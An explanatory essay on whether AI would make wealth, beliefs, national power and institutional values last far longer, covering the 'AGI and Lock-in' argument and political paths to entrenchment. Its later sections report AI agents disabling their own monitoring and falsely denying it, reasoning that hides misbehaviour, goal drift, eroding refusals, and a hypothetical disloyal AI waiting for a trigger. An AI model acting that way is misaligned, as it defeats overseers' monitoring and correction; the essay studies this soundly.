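How far this process goes depends partly on returns. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. For capital's share of income to approach 100%, new machines would have to keep earning that much however many there already were. Otherwise investment would level off, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.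 Wages would then still reduce old gaps, but more slowly than they do now.

Governments could reduce these gaps with taxes. Trammell and Patel recommend a progressive global tax on capital, because investors can move capital out of any single country that taxes it. Economic Forces replies that savers can also escape the tax by saving less. If savers require a 4% return after tax and the government takes half, they will invest only in projects that earn at least 8%. Firms then have fewer machines for each worker, so wages fall. This drawback is serious while wages still matter but becomes less important as they shrink. It doesn't show that taxes can't reduce gaps in wealth.

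Two recent papers support taxing or sharing capital itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that inequality is most likely to stay lower if people receive shares of capital, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) found that wealth taxes cut the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a basic income hardly changed it. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that policy could reverse rising wealth inequality.

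Old fortunes would also last only as long as the law protected them. *Dos Capital*, a collection of replies to Trammell and Patel, questions whether present property rights would survive such a large change, and whether AI systems might come to own most of the capital. Even if nothing else reduced a fortune, a 1% yearly chance of confiscation would give it a half-life of 69 years. At 0.1%, the half-life would be 693 years. So AI would probably strengthen ownership as a channel, but how long a fortune lasted would depend on politics and on whether AI systems helped enforce the law.

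### Shared beliefs

People have usually learned their beliefs from many separate sources, such as parents, priests, neighbours and books. Now many people consult the same few language models, and developers train later models partly on what users write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines whether this feedback loop could make a population settle permanently on false beliefs.

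In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making new but imprecise measurements. The AI combines everyone's estimates and tells them the result, which they combine with their own measurements. But they treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, when it partly repeats what they told it earlier. This makes them too confident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

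The outcome depends on the number of people, n, the weight λ₁ that the AI gives each person's estimate, and the weight λ₂ that each person gives the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old opinion by nλ₁λ₂. With 100 people and weights of 0.04 and 0.2, this product is 0.8, so old opinions fade and the group eventually finds the right answer. With weights of 0.05 and 0.25, it is 1.25, so early errors grow until new measurements can't correct them. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the truth if the product is above 1.

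A large population wouldn't automatically cross this threshold. If the AI averaged its users' estimates, λ₁ would be 1/n, and the result would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. They used four topics from an online debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but real people might be harder to persuade than simulated ones.

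For evidence from real users, they used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over 12 months. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree of related ideas and measured diversity by how far apart the concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop was reducing diversity, the trend should have turned downwards whenever a model trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

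On the study's main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes that could be tested. But over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The study also followed the most active 1% of users to see whether the same individuals became less diverse after updates. All six measures pointed to a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

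Other things may have changed around the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The models they studied are several generations old. People can also write about a narrower range of subjects without agreeing more about them, so less diverse messages are only an indirect sign of shared beliefs.

Some earlier research suggests that AI could increase uniformity. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski of how language models make people's creative ideas more alike, and experiments in which AI use reduced the diversity of opinions. But much of this evidence comes from laboratories. Studies conflict on whether recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, trap people in echo chambers.

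Even with strong evidence of uniformity, we would not know how long the shared views would last. Suppose that 60% of people in one region and 40% in another hold some belief, and that using the same AI brings both to 50%. Researchers studying persistence would compare the regions and conclude that the effect of their different histories had disappeared. But the 50% figure might last for centuries, and the AI might have learned it from what earlier generations wrote.

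The values people learn from an AI model might change when a company updates it, since successive releases often have different values. Differences between groups seem more likely to shrink if most people use the same models. But personalised models could have the opposite effect by reinforcing what each user already believes, so we can't be confident about the direction.

### Relative national power

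For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers, who became much more productive when their countries imported better machines and methods. If machines can replace workers, this advantage disappears. In that case, Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Leapfrogging would also become harder, because a follower adopting a new technology could no longer use low wages to undersell the leader.

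Trammell and Patel cite a 2025 argument by Tom Davidson that the country attracting the most capital could soon far outgrow the rest of the world combined. Suppose a country has 30% of world output and grows by 4% a year while the others grow by 2%. Its share would take about 157 years to reach 90%. If AI raised the growth rates to 40% and 20%, it would take about 20 years.

A country could also increase its lead without better policies if larger economies grew faster. Suppose two economies have outputs of 2 and 1, and each grows continuously at a yearly rate of 10% times its output. The larger one starts at 20% a year and the smaller one at 10%, and both rates rise as output grows. After four years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger economy's lead has grown from two to one to six to one.

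The main objection is that technology and investment cross borders. Other countries could copy the leader's AI, and the leader's own investors might build factories wherever energy and land were cheap. Natural resources could also become a limit. They account for only about 5% of world income today, but Trammell and Patel expect their share to rise eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the available land. A leader without enough land or minerals would then have to share its gains with countries that had them.

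But a country that imports AI can still lose ownership of its capital. In Wossnig's simulation, foreigners gradually come to hold about 70% of the capital in a country that pays foreign companies for AI, and almost all of it if the payments grow as automation spreads. The country can't reach these owners with a domestic wealth tax, but it can tax the payments. Importing AI could therefore keep a country's output high while most of the profits went abroad.

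Overall, AI would probably make an early national lead last longer, but the lead could still be small if the technology spread quickly. A large economy also doesn't guarantee that a country can control others or that its rulers can entrench themselves at home.

### How the channels compare

The table assumes that AI can do nearly all work. The confidence levels are rough judgements about the direction of change, not about how long effects would last.

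| Channel | Evidence from the past | What AI would change | Likely effect on persistence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of production | Cities outlast their original advantages | Production needs power more than local workers | Weaker for old industrial cities | Moderate |
| Where people live | Bombed cities recover | Fewer people move for work | Unclear | Low |
| Inherited skills | Families recover after losing their land | Wages become a smaller share of income | Weaker effect on income | Moderate |
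| Customs taught at home | Some last for many generations | AI tutors take over part of upbringing | Could go either way | Low |
| Ownership | Wages, spending and confiscation reduce old gaps | Capital replaces labour | Stronger while the law protects it | Moderate |
| Differences in belief between groups | Some towns kept distinct attitudes for centuries | People consult the same few models | Weaker, unless models adapt to each user | Low |
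| Beliefs that most people share | Many survive when nobody tests them | Models and users learn from each other | Possibly stronger | Low |
| Relative national power | Poorer countries have often caught up | Cheap labour stops helping them | Stronger | Low to moderate |

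## Could AI systems keep values and institutions unchanged for very long periods?

Fortunes and shared beliefs might last longer after the AI transition, but something would still have to protect the fortunes and repeat the beliefs. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI systems could do this and keep an institution pursuing its original values for millions of years.

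Their claim is about what is technically possible. They don't argue that anyone will build such an institution, or that anyone should, and they assume that it starts with more military and economic power than all its rivals. Its values could be almost anything, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion or a commitment to democracy. The argument has five steps:

1. Store a detailed specification of the values.
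2. Protect it with error correction and copies in many places.
3. Have aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue the goals that people intend, do all the institution's essential work.
4. Check those systems against fresh copies of the original.
5. Make the institution able to survive natural disasters.

### Storing values and correcting errors

Written rules preserve only a small part of what their writers thought. We still have the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about dilemmas that new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind that could answer such questions. This could be an emulation of a human brain, a software copy detailed enough to think as the person did, or an AI system that had talked at length with the rules' writers about how to apply them to borderline cases.

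Either kind of mind would be a computer file, and stray particles and faulty hardware can change the bits in a file. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others, then with three copies the chance that at least two fail and the majority is wrong is about 0.03%. With five copies the chance is about 0.001%, and with seven it is about 0.00003%. Each extra pair of copies makes errors roughly 30 times rarer, so the error rate falls exponentially while the storage needed grows only in proportion to the number of copies. More efficient error-correcting codes need less extra storage.

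In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve data for a billion years. Finnveden used ordinary computer memory's error rate of about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed that the computer corrects each group of copies once a day. The table shows the results for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) after a billion years.

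| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong | Result for the whole petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nothing useful left |
| 3 | 1 in 4 billion | About 2 million errors |
| 5 | Practically zero | 0.01% chance of any error |

An earthquake could still destroy all the copies in one building, so Finnveden also assumed five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and the institution replaces a lost site within a day, the chance that all five fail on the same day is about 0.04% over a billion years. With five copies at each site, 24 of the 25 copies are backups. Trammell objected that using 96% of storage for backups could put an institution at a disadvantage against competitors. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the institution's decision-makers, would need this much protection.

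Long computations need protection too, because one mistake can spoil everything after it. A computer can perform each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common result. To keep the overall risk of error constant in a computation of w steps, the risk at each step must be proportional to 1/w. Each extra copy of a step divides that step's risk by a roughly constant factor, so the number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of w, and the protected computation takes about w log w operations. With the 1% error rate above, making a computation a million times longer would require only eight to ten more copies of each step.

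This part of the argument rests on well-established computer science. Error correction makes a computer store its data and follow its program correctly, but it doesn't prevent a program that runs correctly from learning something that changes its goals.

### Doing and checking the work

An institution could stop depending on people's support only if AI systems ran everything essential, including the army, the power supply and the administration. Nobody yet knows how to align such capable systems reliably. However, Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, so nobody would have to control systems much more intelligent than their supervisors. It could ban rival AI, which would let it use slow and expensive safety methods. Its systems' values would also need to be only roughly right. For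 example, a system could enforce a weapons ban without deciding every borderline case as the institution's founders would have.

Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems will probably end up in control.

The fourth step is possible because software, unlike a person, can be stored and reloaded unchanged. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill imagines a global power that trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then stores copies of the AGI. Whenever the working systems had to interpret the constitution, or had learned enough that their loyalty was in doubt, the global power could reload the original and ask it. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the American constitution.

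For routine work, the institution could reset its systems to a tested state every day. A research system would need to remember more, so less experienced copies of it could supervise it and approve each new design.

### What ended past regimes

No government has lasted for anything like a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AGI could remove the main causes of past failures.

| Cause of instability | Example | What could change with AGI |
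|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and new medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could keep its lead through technological change, which would end once people had invented everything important |
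| Internal revolt | Armies launched coups or let them succeed | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

Other countries can destabilise a government without conquering it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns, but the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 made its government want them again. A regime that controlled only one country would still face such pressures, so the first row requires a world government or something close to it.

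The evidence about ageing is mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

Sandberg's figure is less damaging to the argument than it seems, because most dictators lose power in other ways before they can die of old age. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictator has a 6% chance each year of losing power to a coup, war or revolt, and a 2% chance of dying of old age. The average rule lasts 1 / 0.08, or 12.5 years. Without ageing it lasts 1 / 0.06, or 16.7 years, about four years more. If AI systems cut the yearly risk from coups, wars and revolts to 0.06%, the average would be about 49 years with ageing and 1,667 years without it. A cure for ageing would therefore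 extend the average rule only slightly by itself, but greatly if loyal AI also protected the dictator from being overthrown.

Finnveden and colleagues don't claim their list is complete, and an institution run by AI might fail in a way that no earlier government did.

### Long-lived rulers, designed successors and self-modification

A group's values could also last without a fixed constitution if the people or AI systems that held them never died or changed. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

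A government run by emulated copies of one person might be less united than it sounds. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. Copies of Stalin might be particularly likely to plot against each other. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues expect new AI designs to be more suitable than emulated people.

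Values could also last if rulers designed their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and parents might eventually be able to choose some of their children's preferences. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen were designed to approve of the regime. Even a free society could stop its values from changing by giving each generation the morals of the one before. Fidelity in the turnover formula would then be close to 1 by choice.

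Third, people might modify themselves. A religious believer might remove their own capacity for doubt, or make themselves want to obey a certain teacher and want to keep that desire. They would then never wish to undo it. Long-lived rulers could also use self-modification to avoid changing their minds over thousands of years.

All three mechanisms need much more precise control over minds than anyone has now. If a designer gives a new mind slightly wrong values, it could preserve them just as well as it would have preserved the intended ones.

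### Can a system learn without changing its values?

An AI system that runs an institution has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might alter its goals. Jim Buhler suggested in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* that this wouldn't be a problem if the goals were stored in a separate file that learning didn't change. Finnveden agreed that the institution could then just protect the file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI system's values might be too. Goals also depend on concepts, so a rule to protect "persons" could have a different effect if the system changed its view of what a person is.

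Current AI agents do change as they gain experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that summarised lessons from its past work and used them in later tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after three rounds of building up these lessons. Its weights had not changed, so erasing the lessons would presumably have restored its caution, but the agent would also have lost what it had learned. In the paper's other experiments, models became less safe as they trained themselves on tasks they had generated.

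*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes several ways agents get worse even with fixed weights. For example, they lose details when they compress old memories, and new memories interfere with earlier ones. So an AI system can deteriorate in constant use, even though it doesn't age in storage.

Resetting is the obvious remedy and would work well for jobs that need little memory, but it is harder when a fresh copy has to learn what has happened since the institution stored it. Two related experiments show why. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) had AI agents manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent had one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news stories pushed it towards another, such as reducing emissions. All four models drifted from their goals to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept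 almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. All of these kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds with hardly any drift, but an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Some continued in the wrong direction, while others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the stock-trading experiments.

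A fresh copy could go wrong in the same way if it relied on records from a system that had already drifted. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking many copies, giving each a different summary of events and comparing their conclusions. This should expose a misleading summary, though it would work less well if every summary came from the same corrupted records.

Menon and colleagues also found the opposite problem. When they changed an agent's instructions halfway through a simulation, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. An AI system can therefore be very stable and still not do what its owners want.

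### When every copy makes the same mistake

Comparing copies works only if they don't all make the same mistake, and AI models often do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI "judges", which are models that decide which of two answers is better. If n judges have an average correlation of c between their errors, their votes contain about as much information as this number of independent judges:

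n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. As more judges are added, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.56 even a million judges would provide less information than two independent ones.

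*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using votes from 28 language models. If models share errors, even a very large committee still makes some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Identical copies of one model would be an extreme case of shared errors.

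The exponential improvement from extra copies therefore applies to random hardware faults but not to shared errors of judgement. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a protection against drift that is effectively random, so these results don't refute them. But the results do show that the institution would need other protection against shared mistakes. It could use AI systems of different designs, though it would then have to align each design separately. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

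In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Wei Dai gives an example of how serious a shared mistake could be. In it, a civilisation has permanently adopted the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but every copy of the system approves the design because they all have the same flaw in their reasoning. The civilisation then starts producing something else, even though its official goal hasn't changed.

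Finnveden replied that the civilisation could check its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review it. He thinks a civilisation with plenty of time and an open mind would probably find its mistakes. That is plausible, but an institution that wanted to prevent all change might be the least likely to keep an open mind.

### Unforeseen cases, moral reflection and stagnation

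Even a perfectly preserved rule must be applied to situations its creators never imagined. Researchers already face a small version of this problem when they update AI models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how models keep learning, notes that developers have to decide which old preferences to keep and which to replace, and that different cultures may need different answers. Developers would face these decisions even with a perfect record of the old preferences.

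Finnveden and colleagues would have the stored minds decide new cases. The institution could run several copies, present the arguments to each in a different order and let them discuss the answer. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe option, even if it wasn't the best. This would make decisions more consistent, but it can't guarantee that the founders would have agreed with them, or that the founders had a clear view at all.

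Another objection is that careful thought might eventually lead everyone to similar moral conclusions, wherever they started. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that this is possible. If so, an institution that allowed open-ended reflection could preserve only some sets of values. The values it ended up with might last for millions of years, but there would be little path dependence, because the founders' choices would have had little influence on them.

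An institution could avoid this by banning moral philosophy. At the extreme, it could also stop technological progress and other social change, so that its AI systems had almost nothing new to learn. In reply to Dai, Finnveden described a milder version in which most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology and none would do anything resembling ethics. Finnveden said this seemed like a bad idea, and Dai doubted that an institution could separate technology from philosophy so neatly, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

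Stagnation makes long-term stability much more plausible, but it gives up a great deal. Dai argued that if the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value, this would be more important to know than that the method was feasible. Someone who cared only about keeping a rule in force might accept that loss, but most founders probably would not.

### Evidence from AI companies

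In October 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents weakened the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents took routine coding instructions as permission to do this, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe.

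These incidents are directly relevant to the fourth step, because supervision works only if the supervised systems leave it in place. They show that some of the most advanced agents of 2026 could not be relied on to do so. They are weaker evidence about a mature institution, which could spend decades improving its monitoring and put it beyond its agents' reach.

Companies are also learning from such failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from these failures and reports that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in real use. The company then restored limited access.

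eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. According to The Stack, the reasoning was often shorter and left out evidence of misbehaviour. Finnveden and colleagues hope that supervisors will be able to read an AI system's internal computations directly, instead of relying on what the system writes about itself. They think it more likely than not that a very determined institution could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

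Without that ability, testing could provide only limited assurance. Suppose an institution simulated a million years of an AI system's work and saw no drift. It could then be 95% confident that the yearly chance of drift was below about three in a million, which is equivalent to a half-life of at least 230,000 years. But this estimate would hold only if the simulated years resembled the real ones. A disloyal system might behave well until it received a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number.

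### How long could such an institution last?

If an AI-run institution stayed loyal to its values, natural disasters would be unlikely to end it soon. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If the institution faced the same risk and no others, its half-life would be about 690,000 years.

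The real risk should be lower. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and they can't catch human diseases. If the institution kept copies of everything important around the world, it could rebuild after any local disaster.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could stay stable that long even if it stagnated completely. To last for billions of years, it would have to leave Earth, and so develop or keep the technology to do so. Alien civilisations might also interfere. Leaving aliens aside, they think that a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and they say that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20%.

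Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he doubts that a single power with stable values could take over everywhere and stay in control forever, and he expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Such competition would rule out lock-in for a trillion years but would have little effect on the case for lock-in lasting a few million.

Finnveden and colleagues consider storage and protection from outside threats the most solid parts of their argument, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing reason why total stability is impossible, but they can't rule out every source of drift. A half-life of a million years requires the combined yearly risk from all causes to stay below about seven in ten million. Error correction can easily meet that standard for stored files, but nobody has shown that a system that keeps learning and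 making decisions can meet it.

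## Would anyone be able to impose lasting lock-in?

Even if engineers built AI systems that could keep an institution loyal to fixed values for millions of years, someone would still need enough power to set up such an institution, a reason to do it, and enough time to make it secure. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that nobody in history has had the "uncontested military and economic dominance" that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. They therefore treat lock-in as mainly a political question.

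### How one group could gain that much power

William MacAskill thinks one country or alliance is reasonably likely to become far more powerful than all the others in the decades after AGI. In his essay for Forethought, he expects AI to speed up its own development, so that even a small early lead could soon become decisive. He isn't certain that lock-in would follow, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. Most of that reduction would come from things other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

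Power could also concentrate inside a country. Soldiers can refuse to join a coup, but an automated army might obey whoever controlled its software. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the controller could be an insider who had planted secret instructions, or a foreign hacker. Hacking would be especially tempting because the attacker would both disable the army's owner and gain its weapons. A leading company might entrench itself more quietly, by filing huge numbers of patents or using a temporary lead to shape regulation.

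*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "snap coup" for a sudden takeover by whoever controls the most powerful AI. If snap coups are easy, a government that won an AI race might soon lose power to one of its own engineers. Any particular government would therefore be less likely to last, but the engineer would then have the same chance to impose lock-in, at least until the next coup.

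MacAskill gives several reasons why a dominant group would want to entrench itself. Mass surveillance might seem a sensible precaution against dangerous new weapons and persuasive new ideologies, and it would also protect the people in charge. If medicine or uploading let rulers live for thousands of years, self-interest would make them want to stay in power that long. Idealists might even think it reckless not to lock in their values, in case fascists took over later.

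Many rulers have tried to lock in their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But such attempts can easily fail. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, then died after five years on the throne. Her successor, Elizabeth I, reversed her policy and within a few years was executing Catholics.

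Goldstein and Salib reply that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist to prevent this kind of dominance. They see no obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. They also suggest that new technology might give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, so rulers would have more to fear from a revolt. These are good reasons to doubt that democracies would hand over power voluntarily. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a coup could succeed, because constitutional limits partly depend on soldiers and officials refusing illegal orders, and AI could replace those people.

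### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler could extend their power in stages instead of securing a million years of it at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

After n periods, the regime has lasted 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. This comes to 655,350 years after 16 periods and 1,310,710 after 17, so the regime passes a million years during the 17th period. Its chance of completing that period depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. In every row below, the risk in the first ten years is 10%.

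| How the risk changes | Risk in the 17th period | Chance of lasting 17 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year | practically 100% | practically zero |
| Same risk every period | 10% | 17% |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the period's number) | 0.6% | 70% |
| Half the previous period's risk | 0.00015% | 81% |

A constant 10% risk per period is quite optimistic. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so the regime's risk per year has to halve 16 times by the 17th period, which lasts 655,360 years. The yearly risk must then be about one in six million, which is about a sixth of the risk from natural disasters in Toby Ord's estimate mentioned earlier. The last row of the table requires a yearly risk of about one in 430 billion by then.

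A regime has some chance of surviving forever only if the risks of all its periods add up to a finite number. In the last row, 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on never exceeds 20%, and the chance of survival never falls below about 81%. In the third row, the sum grows without limit, so the regime is certain to fall eventually. But its chance of survival would stay above half for more than 500 periods, and by then the number of years would have about 160 digits. In practice, survival depends on how fast the risk falls in the first few periods.

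### Do large institutions decay?

Robin Hanson doubts that institutions become safer with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he lists several kinds of complex systems that get worse over time. As programmers adapt software to new machines and customers, its parts come to depend on each other in unplanned ways, and further changes become so expensive that the owner eventually replaces the whole system. Legal systems also tend to become more complicated and resistant to change, and the Roman emperor Justinian had to restructure and simplify his empire's laws. Older firms grow more slowly than younger ones, and industries dominated by a few firms innovate much less.

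In one of Hanson's examples, the rate at which firms die does not seem to depend on their age. This corresponds to the first row of the table, where a regime has practically no chance of lasting a million years. Hanson also cites research by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged, so their chance of lasting that long would be even lower than in the first row. Neither example shows the falling risk that lock-in escape velocity requires.

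Immortality alone would not keep values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that cities, clubs and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. He also worries about cultural drift, in which customs change in harmful directions because no rival culture is strong enough to replace them. A world government's values might therefore change even if it stayed in power for a very long time.

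The best reply is that AI might remove the causes of this decay, since a regime could restore its original systems from stored copies. This reply is weaker if the regime has to keep adapting, because each adaptation could add the complications that Hanson describes.

Hanson used to think that a world government would probably not last long, because existing forms of government seem less competent at larger scales. But in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considers one run by "futarchy", in which people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goals were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, even while cultural drift slowly led humanity towards extinction. This suggests that much of his earlier doubt was about competence, which capable AI could also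 provide.

In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a world government could more easily preserve itself, even if it were harmful, because it would have no outside enemies. But he expects the same lack of enemies to make it especially prone to over-reach, promising more than it could deliver.

### Would rivals keep the world changing?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in human history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of that argument and his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks advanced technology could greatly reduce most causes of change, but he is much less sure about competition, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad.

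Rivals can also change a regime without attacking it, as Soviet officials' loss of faith in communism suggests. In a 2005 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan adds that a totalitarian state can't protect its future leaders by isolating them, because isolation would leave it dangerously behind freer countries. He therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

Karnofsky gives three ways in which military competition might end:

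- The first developer of advanced AI could gain an overwhelming lead.
- The major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree never to attack each other.
- Space settlements could turn out to be easier to defend than to conquer.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, has a very similar list: world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence. He finds it difficult to see how, without at least one of these, people could stop competition from taking the world in a direction almost nobody would choose. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or become farmers.

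Assadi shows how to calculate a minimum probability for such a future, though he doesn't estimate how likely it is. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 70% chance that coordination then fails, and a 50% chance that defence then has no strong advantage. If competition is unavoidable without a world government, coordination, or a strong defensive advantage, the chance that it determines the future is at least 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%.

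Even if no ruler imposed lock-in, change might not remain open-ended. If beings that did nothing but reproduce and claim territory always outcompeted the rest, they could fill the galaxy regardless of what anyone had originally wanted. This outcome would be stable, and most early choices would have little lasting effect.

Karnofsky also takes lock-in seriously because an open society has to avoid it in every generation, while a government that wanted it might need only a few years to make it permanent. If the chance of this were 1% per decade, it would be more likely than not to happen within about 700 years. He says he is far from confident in this reasoning. His broader case for the importance of this century doesn't depend on it, because people would still have only one chance to shape the transition to a world that humans no longer run.

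### First claims in space

MacAskill thinks space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent even if nobody conquered anyone else. When defence is much easier than attack, a weak group can keep its territory against a strong one. On Earth, defenders have always lost this advantage because someone invented a weapon that could defeat castles or trenches. But if star systems were still easy to defend once people had invented everything important, their first owners could keep them indefinitely.

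These claims could come surprisingly soon after the AI transition. MacAskill says the Sun probably produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups most powerful at that moment would own nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest.

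Goldstein and Salib object that the first owners of a resource rarely control it forever. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell a resource to people who can make better use of it, and owners who hoard it encourage others to invent substitutes.

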